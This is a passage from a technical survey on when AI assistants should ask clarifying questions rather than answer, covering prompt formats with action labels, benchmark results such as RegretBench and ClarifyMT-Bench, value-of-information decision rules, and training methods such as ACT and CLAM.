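The right action depends on both how clear the request is and what the user wants to do. If the user doesn't say which ferry they mean, assuming it's the next one is fine when they want an arrival time but risky when they want to make a booking. The prompt should therefore include the conditions in the middle column along with the names of the actions, and the examples should show each action at least once.

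*Spec-TOD* (2025) describes a search system with a very similar layout. Its context pairs each past reply with an action, and the model writes the next action and reply together. The prompt describes six actions. One is to tell the user how many offers match and ask for more preferences, so a reply that both informs and asks has its own label. Another is to tell the user that no offer is suitable. Unlike the mixed-initiative format, this system uses a model fine-tuned for the task.

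Each extra action also gives the model another way to choose wrongly. A model that tends to answer rather than ask is especially likely to overuse answering under an assumption, because it can attach an assumption to almost any guess. If under-asking falls after a developer adds this action, the model may have started stating the assumptions behind its guesses instead of asking more questions. The log should therefore record how often the model chooses each action and how often users correct its assumptions. An action classifier with only two labels needs labels for the new actions too.

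### Hiding and checking the labels

Users don't need to see the labels, and some might take "The user's last question was ambiguous" as criticism. The simplest solution is to have the model write the label and the reply in separate fields. A program shows the user only the reply and saves both for the next turn. If the service displays text while the model is writing, the program has to wait until the label is complete. Separate fields also make it harder for a user to influence the model by typing a sentence that looks like a label.

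The program should also check that the label and the reply agree. Almost half of the failures that Deng and colleagues examined came from ChatGPT recognising ambiguity but not producing a usable question, so models do sometimes fail to carry out an action they have chosen. The action classifier from *Learning to Clarify* can do this check. It should receive the reply without the label, because otherwise it might simply copy the label. For a request that needs a question, there are four possible results:

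| Label | Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Question | The action is right, but the question may still be poor |
| Ask | Answer | The model chose correctly but didn't follow its label |
| Answer | Answer | The model chose the wrong action |
| Answer | Question | The label is wrong, but the user gets the right action |

The last result is a reason not to make the model rewrite every reply that disagrees with its label, because that would replace a good question with a guess. It is safer to log the mismatch and have the model choose the action again before writing a new reply. For the same reason, a tester should score the action in the reply, which is what the user sees, and use the label only to find the cause of a mistake.

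A reply can match its label and still be poor. In one bargaining example from Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT plays the seller of a computer table. It chooses to propose a counter-price and does so, but asks for $45 when the seller has already offered the table for $40. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) also describes a case where the model correctly decides to act but takes a suboptimal action. An automatic check of labels would accept both, so a person still needs to read a sample of the replies.

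## After the question: using the reply and stopping

A model that correctly decides to ask can still fail the user. It also has to ask about the missing fact, combine the user's reply with the original request, and answer once it has what it needs instead of asking again.

### From question to answer

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) follows one PACIFIC request through two conversations. The user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" (past losses that can reduce its future tax), and the table gives figures for 2018 and 2019. In the first conversation, a prompted model asks the user for more context. The simulated user repeats the term, and the model replies with 131,028, a wrong total that apparently combines the two years. In the second, a model trained to clarify asks which period the user means. The user says December 31, 2019, and the model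 gives the correct figure, 73,260.

Questions that miss the point seem to be common. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested models on 518 vague search requests, using a simulated user who could only give details from a hidden description of what they wanted. A single question drew no usable information in 60 to 70% of cases, depending on the model. A typical failure was asking only for a city or province. A real person could often have named a city, so the rate may be lower with real users. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. On the software tasks in *Asking What Matters* (2026), success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the share that the user could answer fell.

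After the user answers a clarifying question, the model still has to combine the reply with earlier turns. Su and Healey print a PACIFIC conversation about a company that makes kefir, a fermented milk drink. The user asks for the percentage change in net sales "in that period", the assistant asks which product category they mean, and the user says "Frozen Kefir." The reply gives only the product, so the model must take the calculation from the user's previous request and the years, 2018 and 2019, from earlier turns. Sales rose from $1,434,000 to $1,617,000, so the answer is 12.76%. Earlier in the conversation, the user had asked "How about cheese?" to request sales figures. A model that reads "Frozen Kefir" the same way will give two sales figures instead of a percentage.

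One of the fine-tuned models in Chen and colleagues' study failed to use the user's reply on the Abg-CoQA request about what Meghan asked. The model asked if the user meant where Lizzie saw her father, and the user said no. It then answered the reading the user had just rejected, stating that Lizzie had met her father only once.

Li and colleagues found that, in one version of their training, the model often wrote a question and a plausible answer in the same reply, without waiting for the user. A prompt full of complete conversations could also encourage this, because the model may go on to write the user's next message. A program can prevent it by cutting off the output where that message would begin.

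Mistakes after a question may also be harder for users to catch. In the *Is That Clear?* (2026) experiment, people who received clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the answer and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to keep errors on points the model had asked about than on other points. It would therefore help to repeat the user's choice in the final answer, as in "The carryforward at the end of 2019 was 73,260."

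### Gemini Pro 1.5 after a question

Chen and colleagues' post-clarification score measures the final answers in conversations where the model first asked a question. On PACIFIC, Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 49.7 with standard examples, 32.8 with chain-of-thought examples and 29.5 with mixed-initiative examples. On AmbigSQL, it scored 75.2 with standard examples and 72.2 with chain-of-thought examples. Chen and colleagues did not test mixed-initiative examples on AmbigSQL, and they don't explain why the scores dropped.

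One explanation is that the format distracts the model from the answer. The model has to write a verdict or a label before every reply, including the one after the user's clarification, and this could make it worse at combining the facts or doing the arithmetic. The other explanation is that the format changes which requests the model asks about, so the score covers a different set of requests.

Selection can lower the score without any loss of skill. Suppose a model receives 20 ambiguous requests, 10 easy and 10 hard. After a clarification, it answers 8 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones correctly, whichever format it uses. If it guesses instead of asking, it is always wrong.

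| Format | Requests it asks about | Post-clarification score | Correct answers to all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 10 easy ones | 8 of 10, or 80% | 8, or 40% |
| B | All 20 | 11 of 20, or 55% | 11, or 55% |

Format B scores 25 points lower but gives users three more correct answers.

The number of requests Gemini asked about varied by format. The published action scores allow an estimate of these numbers, assuming the test covered all 1,982 turns in PACIFIC's validation set. The last column gives the estimated score for requests that Gemini answered straight away.

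| Format | Questions asked (estimate) | Of these, on clear requests | Post-clarification score | Score without a question (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 173 | 7 | 49.7 | 60 |
| Chain-of-thought | 304 | 70 | 32.8 | 56 |
| Mixed-initiative | 367 | 105 | 29.5 | 69 |

Selection is therefore a problem, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Suppose Gemini asked about the same 173 requests in every format and always scored 49.7 on them. The other 194 requests would then have to average only 11.5 to bring the mixed-initiative average down to 29.5. About half of those 194 were clear requests, which should have been fairly easy to answer.

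General distraction doesn't explain the drop in performance well either, at least for the mixed-initiative format. Immediate answers in that format scored about nine points higher than those in the standard format, though partly because the model guessed at fewer ambiguous requests. The needless questions themselves may have caused some of the drop. A simulated user with nothing to clarify might move on to another item on its list, and the model would then answer a different request from the one being tested.

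The drop on AmbigSQL is small enough that selection could explain it. If Gemini's only wrong actions there were failures to ask, the chain-of-thought format led it to ask roughly 150 more questions. A 63% success rate on those would be enough to lower the score from 75.2 to 72.2. The share of correct queries over the whole test still rose from 63.5% to 70.3%.

Two other PACIFIC results show that answers can get worse even when the set of requests stays the same. Su and Healey's fine-tuned Llama model asked on 68% of the 320 ambiguous turns and gave 62 correct final answers. Another version was trained on one-sentence reasons for each action and also received such reasons during the test. It asked on 96% of the ambiguous turns but gave only 39 correct final answers. It did better than the first version on clear turns. GPT-4o wrote the reasons to explain actions it could already see, so the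 high rate of asking is weak evidence of the Llama model's own judgement.

Li and colleagues used prompts alone with Qwen2.5 7B. The model scored 31.2 when it answered every request immediately and 17.7 when it always asked a question first. Its questions followed a fixed template, so a better question might have lowered the score less.

A tester can separate the two explanations by using the same request, the same clarifying question and the same user reply with every prompt format, and having the model write only the final answer. Any difference in the answers then comes from the prompt, not from which requests the model asked about.

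### Regret as a measure of the whole conversation

A score for the whole conversation covers every request, so it avoids the selection problem. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a score with a benchmark called RegretBench. Their work is the closest recent test of using examples in a prompt to steer a model over several turns.

Each test item pairs an ambiguous request with a list of possible meanings, one of which the user intends. The model can word its questions freely. A program matches each question to a detail that separates the meanings, such as a city or a year, or marks it as unsupported. GPT-5 Nano then writes the user's reply. The benchmark has 6,287 general questions and 377 product searches. The researchers kept only requests whose wording gives a reason to ask for clarification. They kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because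 several forts share the name, but dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because almost everyone means the footballer.

The reward for a conversation is

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The cost grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Penalties apply to unsupported questions, vague or contradictory replies from the user, questions after the meaning is already clear, and failure to answer before the limit. Regret compares this reward with that of a reference planner, a program that knows the possible meanings and the details that separate them:

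regret = planner's reward − model's reward

normalised regret = regret / (planner's reward − reward for the best immediate answer)

Suppose the planner earns 0.95, the best immediate answer earns 0.50 and the model earns 0.77. The model's regret is 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18, and its normalised regret is 0.18 / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.4. A normalised regret of 0 matches the planner, and anything above 1 is worse than the best immediate answer.

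Ta and colleagues tested 13 models on the general questions, with a cooperative user and at most five clarifying questions. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, K2-V2 and K2-Think V2. These four show the range:

| Model | Found the right meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
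|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout succeeded as often as GPT-4.1 but needed nearly twice as many questions, which removed almost all of its advantage over answering immediately. K2-Think V2 asked three times as many questions as Gemini, but its cost was 33 times as high, mostly because its replies were long. Qwen and Grok earned more with their reasoning mode on, while DeepSeek earned slightly more with it off.

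### One model dialogue or short guidance

Ta and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. The first was a sample dialogue in which a user asks where the City-County Building is, the assistant asks which city, the user says Salt Lake City and the assistant answers. It came with warnings against repeating questions, asking the user for the answer and listing every possible meaning. The second was short guidance on when to ask and when to answer, with three examples. Two show a good question and one that is too general. The other shows that the assistant should answer once it knows the city instead of confirming it again.

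| Model and prompt | Found the right meaning | Questions | Cost plus penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, no addition | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.146 | 0.566 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, model dialogue | 69.3% | 0.95 | 0.122 | 0.571 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, guidance | 71.5% | 1.01 | 0.129 | 0.586 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, no addition | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.210 | 0.565 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, model dialogue | 77.0% | – | 0.202 | 0.568 |
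| Llama 4 Maverick, guidance | 77.6% | 1.60 | 0.201 | 0.575 |

The table leaves out Maverick's number of questions with the model dialogue because the paper seems to contain a copying error. The figures the paper lists there for Maverick's questions, cost and penalties are the same as Qwen's with no addition, and they don't add up to Maverick's reward. The 0.202 is the success rate minus the reward.

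Guidance gave both models their highest reward, but the gains were small. Qwen gained 0.020, compared with a gap of 0.093 between it and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About four fifths of Qwen's gain came from smaller deductions from its reward, and the rest from finding the right meaning more often. With the model dialogue, Qwen asked fewer questions but found the right meaning less often. In this test, prompting made conversations shorter and tidier but hardly helped the model work out what users wanted.

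The test can't show whether rules or examples work better, because both additions contain some of each. It also includes no clear requests, so it can't show whether either addition prevents needless questions about them. The reward favours short conversations, but an extra question might be well worth asking in a medical service.

Both prompt additions were also tested only with a cooperative user. Without the additions, Qwen's reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43 with vague users and 0.40 with contradictory ones, and it asked roughly twice as many questions. Maverick also asked more questions, but its success rate fell by less than a percentage point. On product searches, Maverick's normalised regret was 0.99 and Qwen's was 1.07, so neither did clearly better than the best immediate answer.

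### Six kinds of user in ClarifyMT-Bench

ClarifyMT-Bench looks more closely at difficult replies. Luo and colleagues divide ambiguity into five kinds:

- Linguistic: the words have several meanings, as when "seal" could be an animal or a stamp.
- Intent: the goal is unclear, as in "Help me write a report."
- Contextual: a person, place or time is missing, such as the date for a weather forecast.
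- Epistemic: the user assumes knowledge that the model may not have, as in "You remember the new update, right?"
- Interactional: the user's reply is itself unclear, as in "Sort of, I guess."

The first four kinds cover the opening requests, and the fifth comes from six simulated user behaviours. Pairing each of the 1,020 requests with each behaviour gives 6,120 conversations. In one, a user wants a plan for a three-day trip, and the assistant asks about the destination, dates, budget and activities. The table shows how each type of user might reply, what the model should do next, and the percentage of cases in which four of the ten tested models did it.

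| User | Example reply | Correct action | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Gives a city, dates, a budget and an activity | Answer | 69.2 | 48.7 | 36.8 | 96.6 |
| Vague | "Somewhere in Japan in early spring" | Ask | 81.9 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 36.5 |
| Off-topic | Asks if Japan is safe | Ask | 89.1 | 94.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 |
| Contradictory | Wants a cheap trip, then a fancy one | Ask | 82.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 42.4 |
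| Factually wrong | Wants to see the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto | Ask | 69.9 | 83.7 | 93.7 | 38.8 |
| Refusing | Tells the assistant to just make the plan | Answer | 40.7 | 14.5 | 35.6 | 72.9 |
| Average | | | 72.1 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 57.9 |

Luo and colleagues' main conclusion is that models answer too early, and Qwen 2.5 7B did answer after most vague replies. But once the user had replied, the larger models often kept asking for too long. Claude asked again after 63% of precise replies, and Gemini after 85% of refusals. A model that always asked again would average 66.7, not far below the best result, 77.1 for Llama 3.1 70B.

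The test prompt is partly responsible because it tells models to ask whenever essential information is missing, with no exception for users who don't want to give it.

The researchers also report that accuracy drops as conversations get longer. GPT-4.1 goes from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. But for all ten models, the second-turn score is within a point of the first-turn score multiplied by the average across the six users. For GPT-4.1, this is 0.777 × 0.721, or 56.0%. The second-turn score therefore seems to be the share of conversations in which both decisions were right, which would make it lower even if the model didn't get any worse. Third-turn scores still ranged from 20.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 79.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

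Prompting the small models to reason step by step made them ask more, which hurt Llama 3.1 8B and helped Qwen. Llama already asked too often after precise replies, and the prompt lowered its accuracy on those replies from 48.3% to 12.7% and its average from 71.2 to 64.7. Qwen had asked too rarely, so its average rose from 57.9 to 66.4. When Llama instead had to identify the type of ambiguity, as in Tang and colleagues' method, it answered after 74.5% of precise replies but only 29.2% of refusals. Knowing what information is missing seems to help a model stop asking once the user supplies it, but the model needs a separate rule for users who refuse to clarify.

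### What the example conversations should show

An example that ends with a clarifying question shows the model when to ask but not what to do next. Too many such examples could lead to repeated questions, as in De Min and colleagues' image tests. So at least some examples should continue to the answer, and some should include an unhelpful reply.

The ferry company from the mixed-initiative section can illustrate three such exchanges.

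| Request | Clarifying question | User's reply | Assistant's next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time will I reach South Island? | Are you taking the 9:00 or the 14:00 ferry? | The early one. | The 9:00 ferry arrives at 10:10. |
| Book me a ticket to North Island for tomorrow. | For the 9:00 or the 14:00 ferry? | Whichever suits my plans. | I don't know your plans. Would you like to travel in the morning or the afternoon? |
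| How long is the crossing? | To North Island or South Island? | Just tell me. | It takes 40 minutes to North Island and 70 to South Island. |

In the first exchange, the assistant combines the island from the request with the ferry from the reply, then stops. In the second, it asks another, easier question because the reply doesn't settle the time and a wrong booking could cost the user money. This example should continue until the user chooses and the assistant books the ticket. In the third, the user refuses to choose, so the assistant gives both answers, which takes less effort than another question.

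The instruction can state the same rule, that the assistant should answer once it has every detail it needs and none of them conflict. If the user declines to clarify or doesn't know, the assistant should answer for each possible meaning of the request, or state an assumption and answer on that basis. If neither is safe, as when making a booking, it should explain what it can't do without the missing detail.

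A program should also limit the number of questions, because examples can't guarantee that the model will stop asking. In the mixed-initiative format, it can remove "Ask a Clarification Question" from the list of actions after, say, two questions. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) similarly requires an answer on the last turn of its test. It also reports the share of conversations in which the model asks at least one question after it has everything it needs. A developer who logs this figure separately for precise, vague and refusing users can see which of the three exchanges needs better examples.

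## When to use something other than a prompt

A cap can stop a model from asking for too long, but it doesn't tell the model when a question is worth the user's time. A simple rule does. Let p₀ be the chance of a right answer without asking and p₁ the chance after asking. V is how much better a right answer is than a wrong one, and c is what the question costs the user. Asking raises the expected value by (p₁ − p₀) × V, so the assistant should ask if

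(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

Suppose V is 1, c is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.95. If p₀ is 0.7, asking a question gains 0.25, which is more than c, so the assistant should ask. If p₀ is 0.9, asking gains only 0.05, so the assistant should answer. The two options are equal when p₀ is 0.85. If a mistake would do more harm, as with a wrong ferry booking, V might be 5. Asking would then gain 0.25 even when p₀ is 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

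Under this rule, a question isn't worth asking when one reading is very likely, as with "She's from Boston", or when the model has so little information about the subject that p₁ stays low whatever the user says.

Decision theorists call the gain from asking the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). The cost c can change from moment to moment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If the assistant looks for a missing detail itself, the person stays free to help with the other tasks.

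### The threshold hidden in the examples

Example conversations also set a threshold implicitly. Suppose the assistant in the examples asks a question when a guess would be right 60% of the time and answers when it would be right 90% of the time. A model that copies this pattern will switch from asking to answering somewhere in between, and the mix of questions and answers in the prompt may shift that point. The examples also don't represent V or c, so if a ferry company adds bookings to a service that only gave out information, the developer has to rewrite the examples and test them again.

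An obvious solution is to state the costs in the prompt. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* tests this with the following reward:

reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the final answer

The table shows how often three models asked a question on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions. Each model could answer, ask one question or give answers for several meanings. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The penalty for asking a question, α, was 0, 2 or 20, and the penalty for each word, β, was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. All three models had the penalties in their prompts, but only Gemma was trained to use them.

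| Model | Question costs 0 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when questions carried a high penalty as when they carried none. Gemini 3 Flash changed its behavior in the right direction, but it listed several answers in 58% of conversations even when the penalty on words was highest. On ambiguous questions, its average reward was −19.9, compared with 6.6 for Gemma, although its answers were more accurate. On clear questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher average reward than Gemma (51.8 against 31.4), probably because it has more factual knowledge.

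To train Gemma, the researchers sampled 192 conversations with a simulated user for each question. For each pair of costs, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the question's meanings. They then trained Gemma on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging across meanings matters because a lucky guess can earn a high reward in a single conversation.

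On PACIFIC, the trained model scored 54.3 on ambiguous requests and 65.7 on clear ones. With a step-by-step prompt instead of training, Gemma scored 33.0 and 52.1, less than the 42.4 and 56.9 it would have scored by always answering at once. Some of the improvement came from better answers, because the training also covered answering. But the trained model also adapted when the penalty for asking a question rose from 0 to 20, making 62% of the changes in behaviour that would have raised its score, while the prompted versions made 2 to 3%. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

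Newer models may follow such numbers better. A developer can check by running the same requests with a very low and a very high cost and seeing whether the share of questions changes much.

### Scoring the request before replying

A program can directly control the threshold for asking a clarifying question if it separates the decision to ask from the reply. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) uses a short prompt with five sample questions, each marked "True" or "False" for ambiguity. For a new question, the program looks up the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word. If the probability is above a threshold, the program uses another prompt to have the model write a clarifying question. Otherwise the model answers.

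They tested CLAM on GPT-3 models with 200 pairs of trivia questions. In one pair, the clear question asks where in England Dame Judi Dench was born, and the vague one asks where "she" was born. A right answer lost a fifth of its value if the model had asked for clarification of a clear question. An ordinary prompt that told the models to ask about ambiguous or imprecise questions rarely got them to do so, so it improved accuracy only slightly. CLAM improved accuracy much more and led to few needless questions. Like Su and Cardie's models, the GPT-3 models could detect ambiguity that they didn't act on.

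The decision rule suggests where to put the threshold. Let q be the probability that a request is ambiguous, and g the average gain from asking about an ambiguous one. If asking about a clear request gains nothing, the assistant should ask when q × g > c, or

q > c / g

Suppose V is 1 and a clarification raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.95 on ambiguous requests, so g is 0.45. The threshold is 0.22 if the penalty for asking a question is 0.1, and rises to 0.67 if the penalty is 0.3. The developer can change the threshold without editing the examples.

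The calculation assumes that about 70% of the requests the model scores at 0.7 really are ambiguous. Many of Su and Cardie's models called too many clear questions ambiguous, so choosing the threshold by testing several values on labelled requests is safer. This also offsets any general bias towards "True" or "False". No threshold helps if the model gives clear requests higher scores than ambiguous ones.

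If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, a program can run the check 20 times and estimate the probability from how often the model writes "True". Near 50%, however, this estimate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

CLAM's score doesn't show whether one meaning is much more likely than the others. Zhang and Choi designed a method called Intent-Sim to measure this. It simulates several exchanges in which an assistant asks a clarifying question and a user replies, and then calculates the entropy of the users' intended meanings:

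entropy = −Σ p(m) × log p(m)

Here p(m) is the share of simulated users who meant m. If someone asks who won the US Open, and ten simulated users split evenly between the men's and women's singles, the entropy is 0.69. If nine mean the men's singles, it is 0.33. In four of six combinations of model and task, Intent-Sim was better than other uncertainty measures at finding requests worth clarifying.

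Entropy is still only part of the rule, because it doesn't measure p₁. In the same study, clarifications raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on factual questions from 40.0% to 50.9%. In a translation task with two possible French versions of each ambiguous sentence, they lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 40.9%, which Zhang and Choi attribute to the model's weak translation. Asking about the translation would therefore have been a mistake for Llama even if answering took the user no effort. On the same task, clarifications raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50.0% to 85.8%.

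### Estimating the value of each question

Some newer methods estimate both sides of the decision rule for every request. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands from the user. They tested this on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without any tuning, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high.

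Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a similar method, REVOIR, in more detail. It works in four steps:

1. A language model suggests several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It writes several possible questions and simulates how the user would reply to them, depending on what they want.
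3. For each simulated reply, it updates the scores, chooses the best action and estimates how satisfied the user would be.
4. The program subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. It asks the best question only if the result is higher than the estimate for acting at once.

This differs from measuring uncertainty alone. If a ferry passenger asks for the price without saying which of two islands they want to visit, the entropy is high. But both crossings cost €12, so REVOIR would calculate no gain from asking which island.

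One test, ADAPT, has an assistant prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With REVOIR, Llama 3.1 70B met 49.5% of new users' preferences, or 56.0% when its prompt included other users' preferences as examples. A version of the model fine-tuned to ask questions met about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR with examples. An assistant that always asked met about 50%. The figures for the fine-tuned model and the assistant that always asked come from the earlier paper that introduced ADAPT.

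On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR also gave more correct answers than prompting GPT-5.4-mini to reason before choosing an action. The prompted model asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low". A simple entropy threshold and a version of REVOIR designed only to reduce uncertainty gave nearly as many correct answers as the full method, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

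The basic rule assumes that a wrong answer ends the conversation. Often the user can correct it, and then answering immediately also brings in information. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in a test with Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. This suggests that a chat assistant can often answer with a guess when a booking system should ask first.

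REVOIR's main drawback is that it needs many model calls. The factual test used five possible meanings and five candidate questions, so a single decision could involve dozens of simulated replies and ratings. The method also plans only one question ahead and has so far been tested only with simulated users.

### Asking the user or checking with a tool

An assistant with access to a database can often find a missing fact without the user's help. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer requests for a shop and an airline. Of these, 89.1% concerned information in the company's systems or rules, and 10.9% information from the user. When a customer wants a "later" flight, only the customer can say how late, but the assistant should look up the ticket number itself.

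Their method, ProUR, chooses between acting, asking the user and checking with tools. A model suggests five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probabilities of possible next actions under each. The total uncertainty about the next action then splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each interpretation

Suppose a request has two interpretations. If one definitely calls for the 9:00 ferry and the other for the 14:00, the total uncertainty is 0.69, all from disagreement between the interpretations, and the assistant should ask the user. If a fare is equally likely to be valid or expired under both interpretations, the total is again 0.69, but all of it lies within the interpretations. The user can't resolve that, so the assistant should check the system. ProUR asks when disagreement is above 0.25, and otherwise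 checks when the remaining uncertainty is above 0.20. These thresholds were chosen using 240 labelled steps.

The table shows results with the small open model Qwen3-8B as the assistant.

| How the assistant got missing information | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Could only check with tools | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Could only ask the user | 25.2% | 23.2 |
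| A prompt chose between acting, asking and checking | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| ProUR chose by measuring uncertainty | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The prompt achieved more than three quarters of ProUR's gain over the basic assistant, so it's worth adding "check with a tool" to the list of actions in a mixed-initiative prompt before building anything more complicated.

ProUR's questions come from a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with a reward that Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, had introduced for questions to users:

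reward = average log-probability of the user's goal after the exchange − average before it

The averages are over the tokens in a written description of the goal. If the average rises from −1.2 to −1.0, the question scores 0.2. Asking nothing scores 0, so a question that lowers the average scores worse than not asking.

Deng, Li and colleagues also tested on τ-bench, adding a model that could ask the user questions. Without it, Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of tasks. An untrained 1.7B model asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered this to 14.9%, while the trained version asked 1.3 and raised it to 17.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model with only a prompt, reached 18.1% with 3.9 questions. These differences are small, and half of each score depends on just 50 airline tasks, so the average over five assistants is better evidence. That average was 23.6% with no added model, 23.0% with a prompted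 Qwen3-8B asking the questions and 27.3% with the trained model.

Rewarding questions that another model rated highly reduced success to 13.2%, lower than with no questions at all. A well-worded question evidently doesn't always bring in useful information.

### Training with ACT

A fine-tuned model can choose between answering and asking without any examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues developed a method called action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. ACT works as follows:

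1. For each assistant turn in the training conversations, treat the real reply as the better one. Have a large model write a worse reply that takes the opposite action.
2. During training, have the model write its own reply to the same turn.
3. If this reply takes the wrong action, use it as the worse reply in the pair.
4. If the action is right, continue the conversation with a simulated user until the model answers. If the final answer is good, the whole exchange replaces the better reply. If not, it replaces the worse one.
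5. Update the weights using the new pair, and repeat.

The model therefore learns from its own mistakes, including conversations where it asked a sensible question and then answered wrongly. The table compares ACT with ordinary fine-tuning on the real replies. Both start from Zephyr 7B and use PACIFIC.

| Training conversations | Method | Macro F1 | Trajectory score | Post-clarification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
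| 50 | Fine-tuning | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| 50 | ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| 250 | Fine-tuning | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| 250 | ACT | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

With 250 conversations, ACT and fine-tuning both beat the best macro F1 from prompting the much larger Gemini Pro 1.5 (85.7). ACT helps most when data is scarce. Its lead over fine-tuning in macro F1 is 13.2 points with 50 conversations and 2.7 with 250. Model size alone didn't make up for a lack of data. Chen and Sun report a trajectory score of 45.6 for a fine-tuned Gemini Pro and 61.9 for ACT.

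Chen and colleagues also tested ACT with parts removed, using 50 conversations. Macro F1 fell from 82.2 to 63.2 when they chose the actions in each pair at random, and to 74.8 when they left out the model's own replies. Leaving out the simulated conversations hardly changed macro F1 but lowered the post-clarification score from 57.2 to 50.1, so the simulation mainly teaches the model what to do after it asks a clarifying question.

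ACT was trained and tested with the same action classifier and user simulator, so it may have learned to ask questions that suit this simulator, an advantage the prompted models didn't have.

On AmbigSQL, a model that learned when to ask still often wrote incorrect SQL. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 conversations, Zephyr chose correctly between asking and answering 99.8% of the time, but only 51.0% of its final queries were correct. ACT raised this to 52.3%, and even fine-tuning on all 14,000 conversations gave only 63.1%. Gemini Pro 1.5 reached 70.3% with chain-of-thought examples, despite choosing the right action just 79.4% of the time. A small tuned model could decide when to ask and leave the SQL to a larger one, much as Deng, Zhang and colleagues paired a trained planner with ChatGPT.

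Choosing almost perfectly between answering and asking may also be easier on AmbigSQL than with real users, because a single model wrote all the vague requests and may have given them a recognisable style. More training data won't help much if the labels are unreliable. On Abg-CoQA, where people often disagree about the labels, ACT's macro F1 was 52.3 with 50 training conversations and 53.3 with 250, while a model that never asked would score about 47.

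Developers without labelled conversations can generate training data. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, have five language models answer the same request and group the answers by meaning. The request counts as unclear if the entropy of the groups is at least 0.45, so one different answer out of five is enough (entropy 0.50). Models can also disagree because some lack the relevant knowledge, so a reasoning model separately judges whether the request lacks information, and another model settles any conflict.

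An 8B model trained on about 10,000 examples made this way correctly judged whether clarification was needed for 81.9%, 87.0% and 65.2% of requests in three test sets. The larger Qwen3-32B, without this training, scored 76.9%, 84.3% and 57.8%. Another method, which used about 120,000 training examples, did about as well as CLAIM.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the developer has and how serious a mistake would be. The amounts of data in the table come from the experiments above, so they are starting points, not minimum requirements.

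| Situation | Method to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled data, and mistakes are cheap to correct | A prompt with an explicit list of actions | The threshold stays hidden |
| A few hundred labelled turns and access to token probabilities | An ambiguity score with a threshold, as in CLAM | The score ignores how much a question would help |
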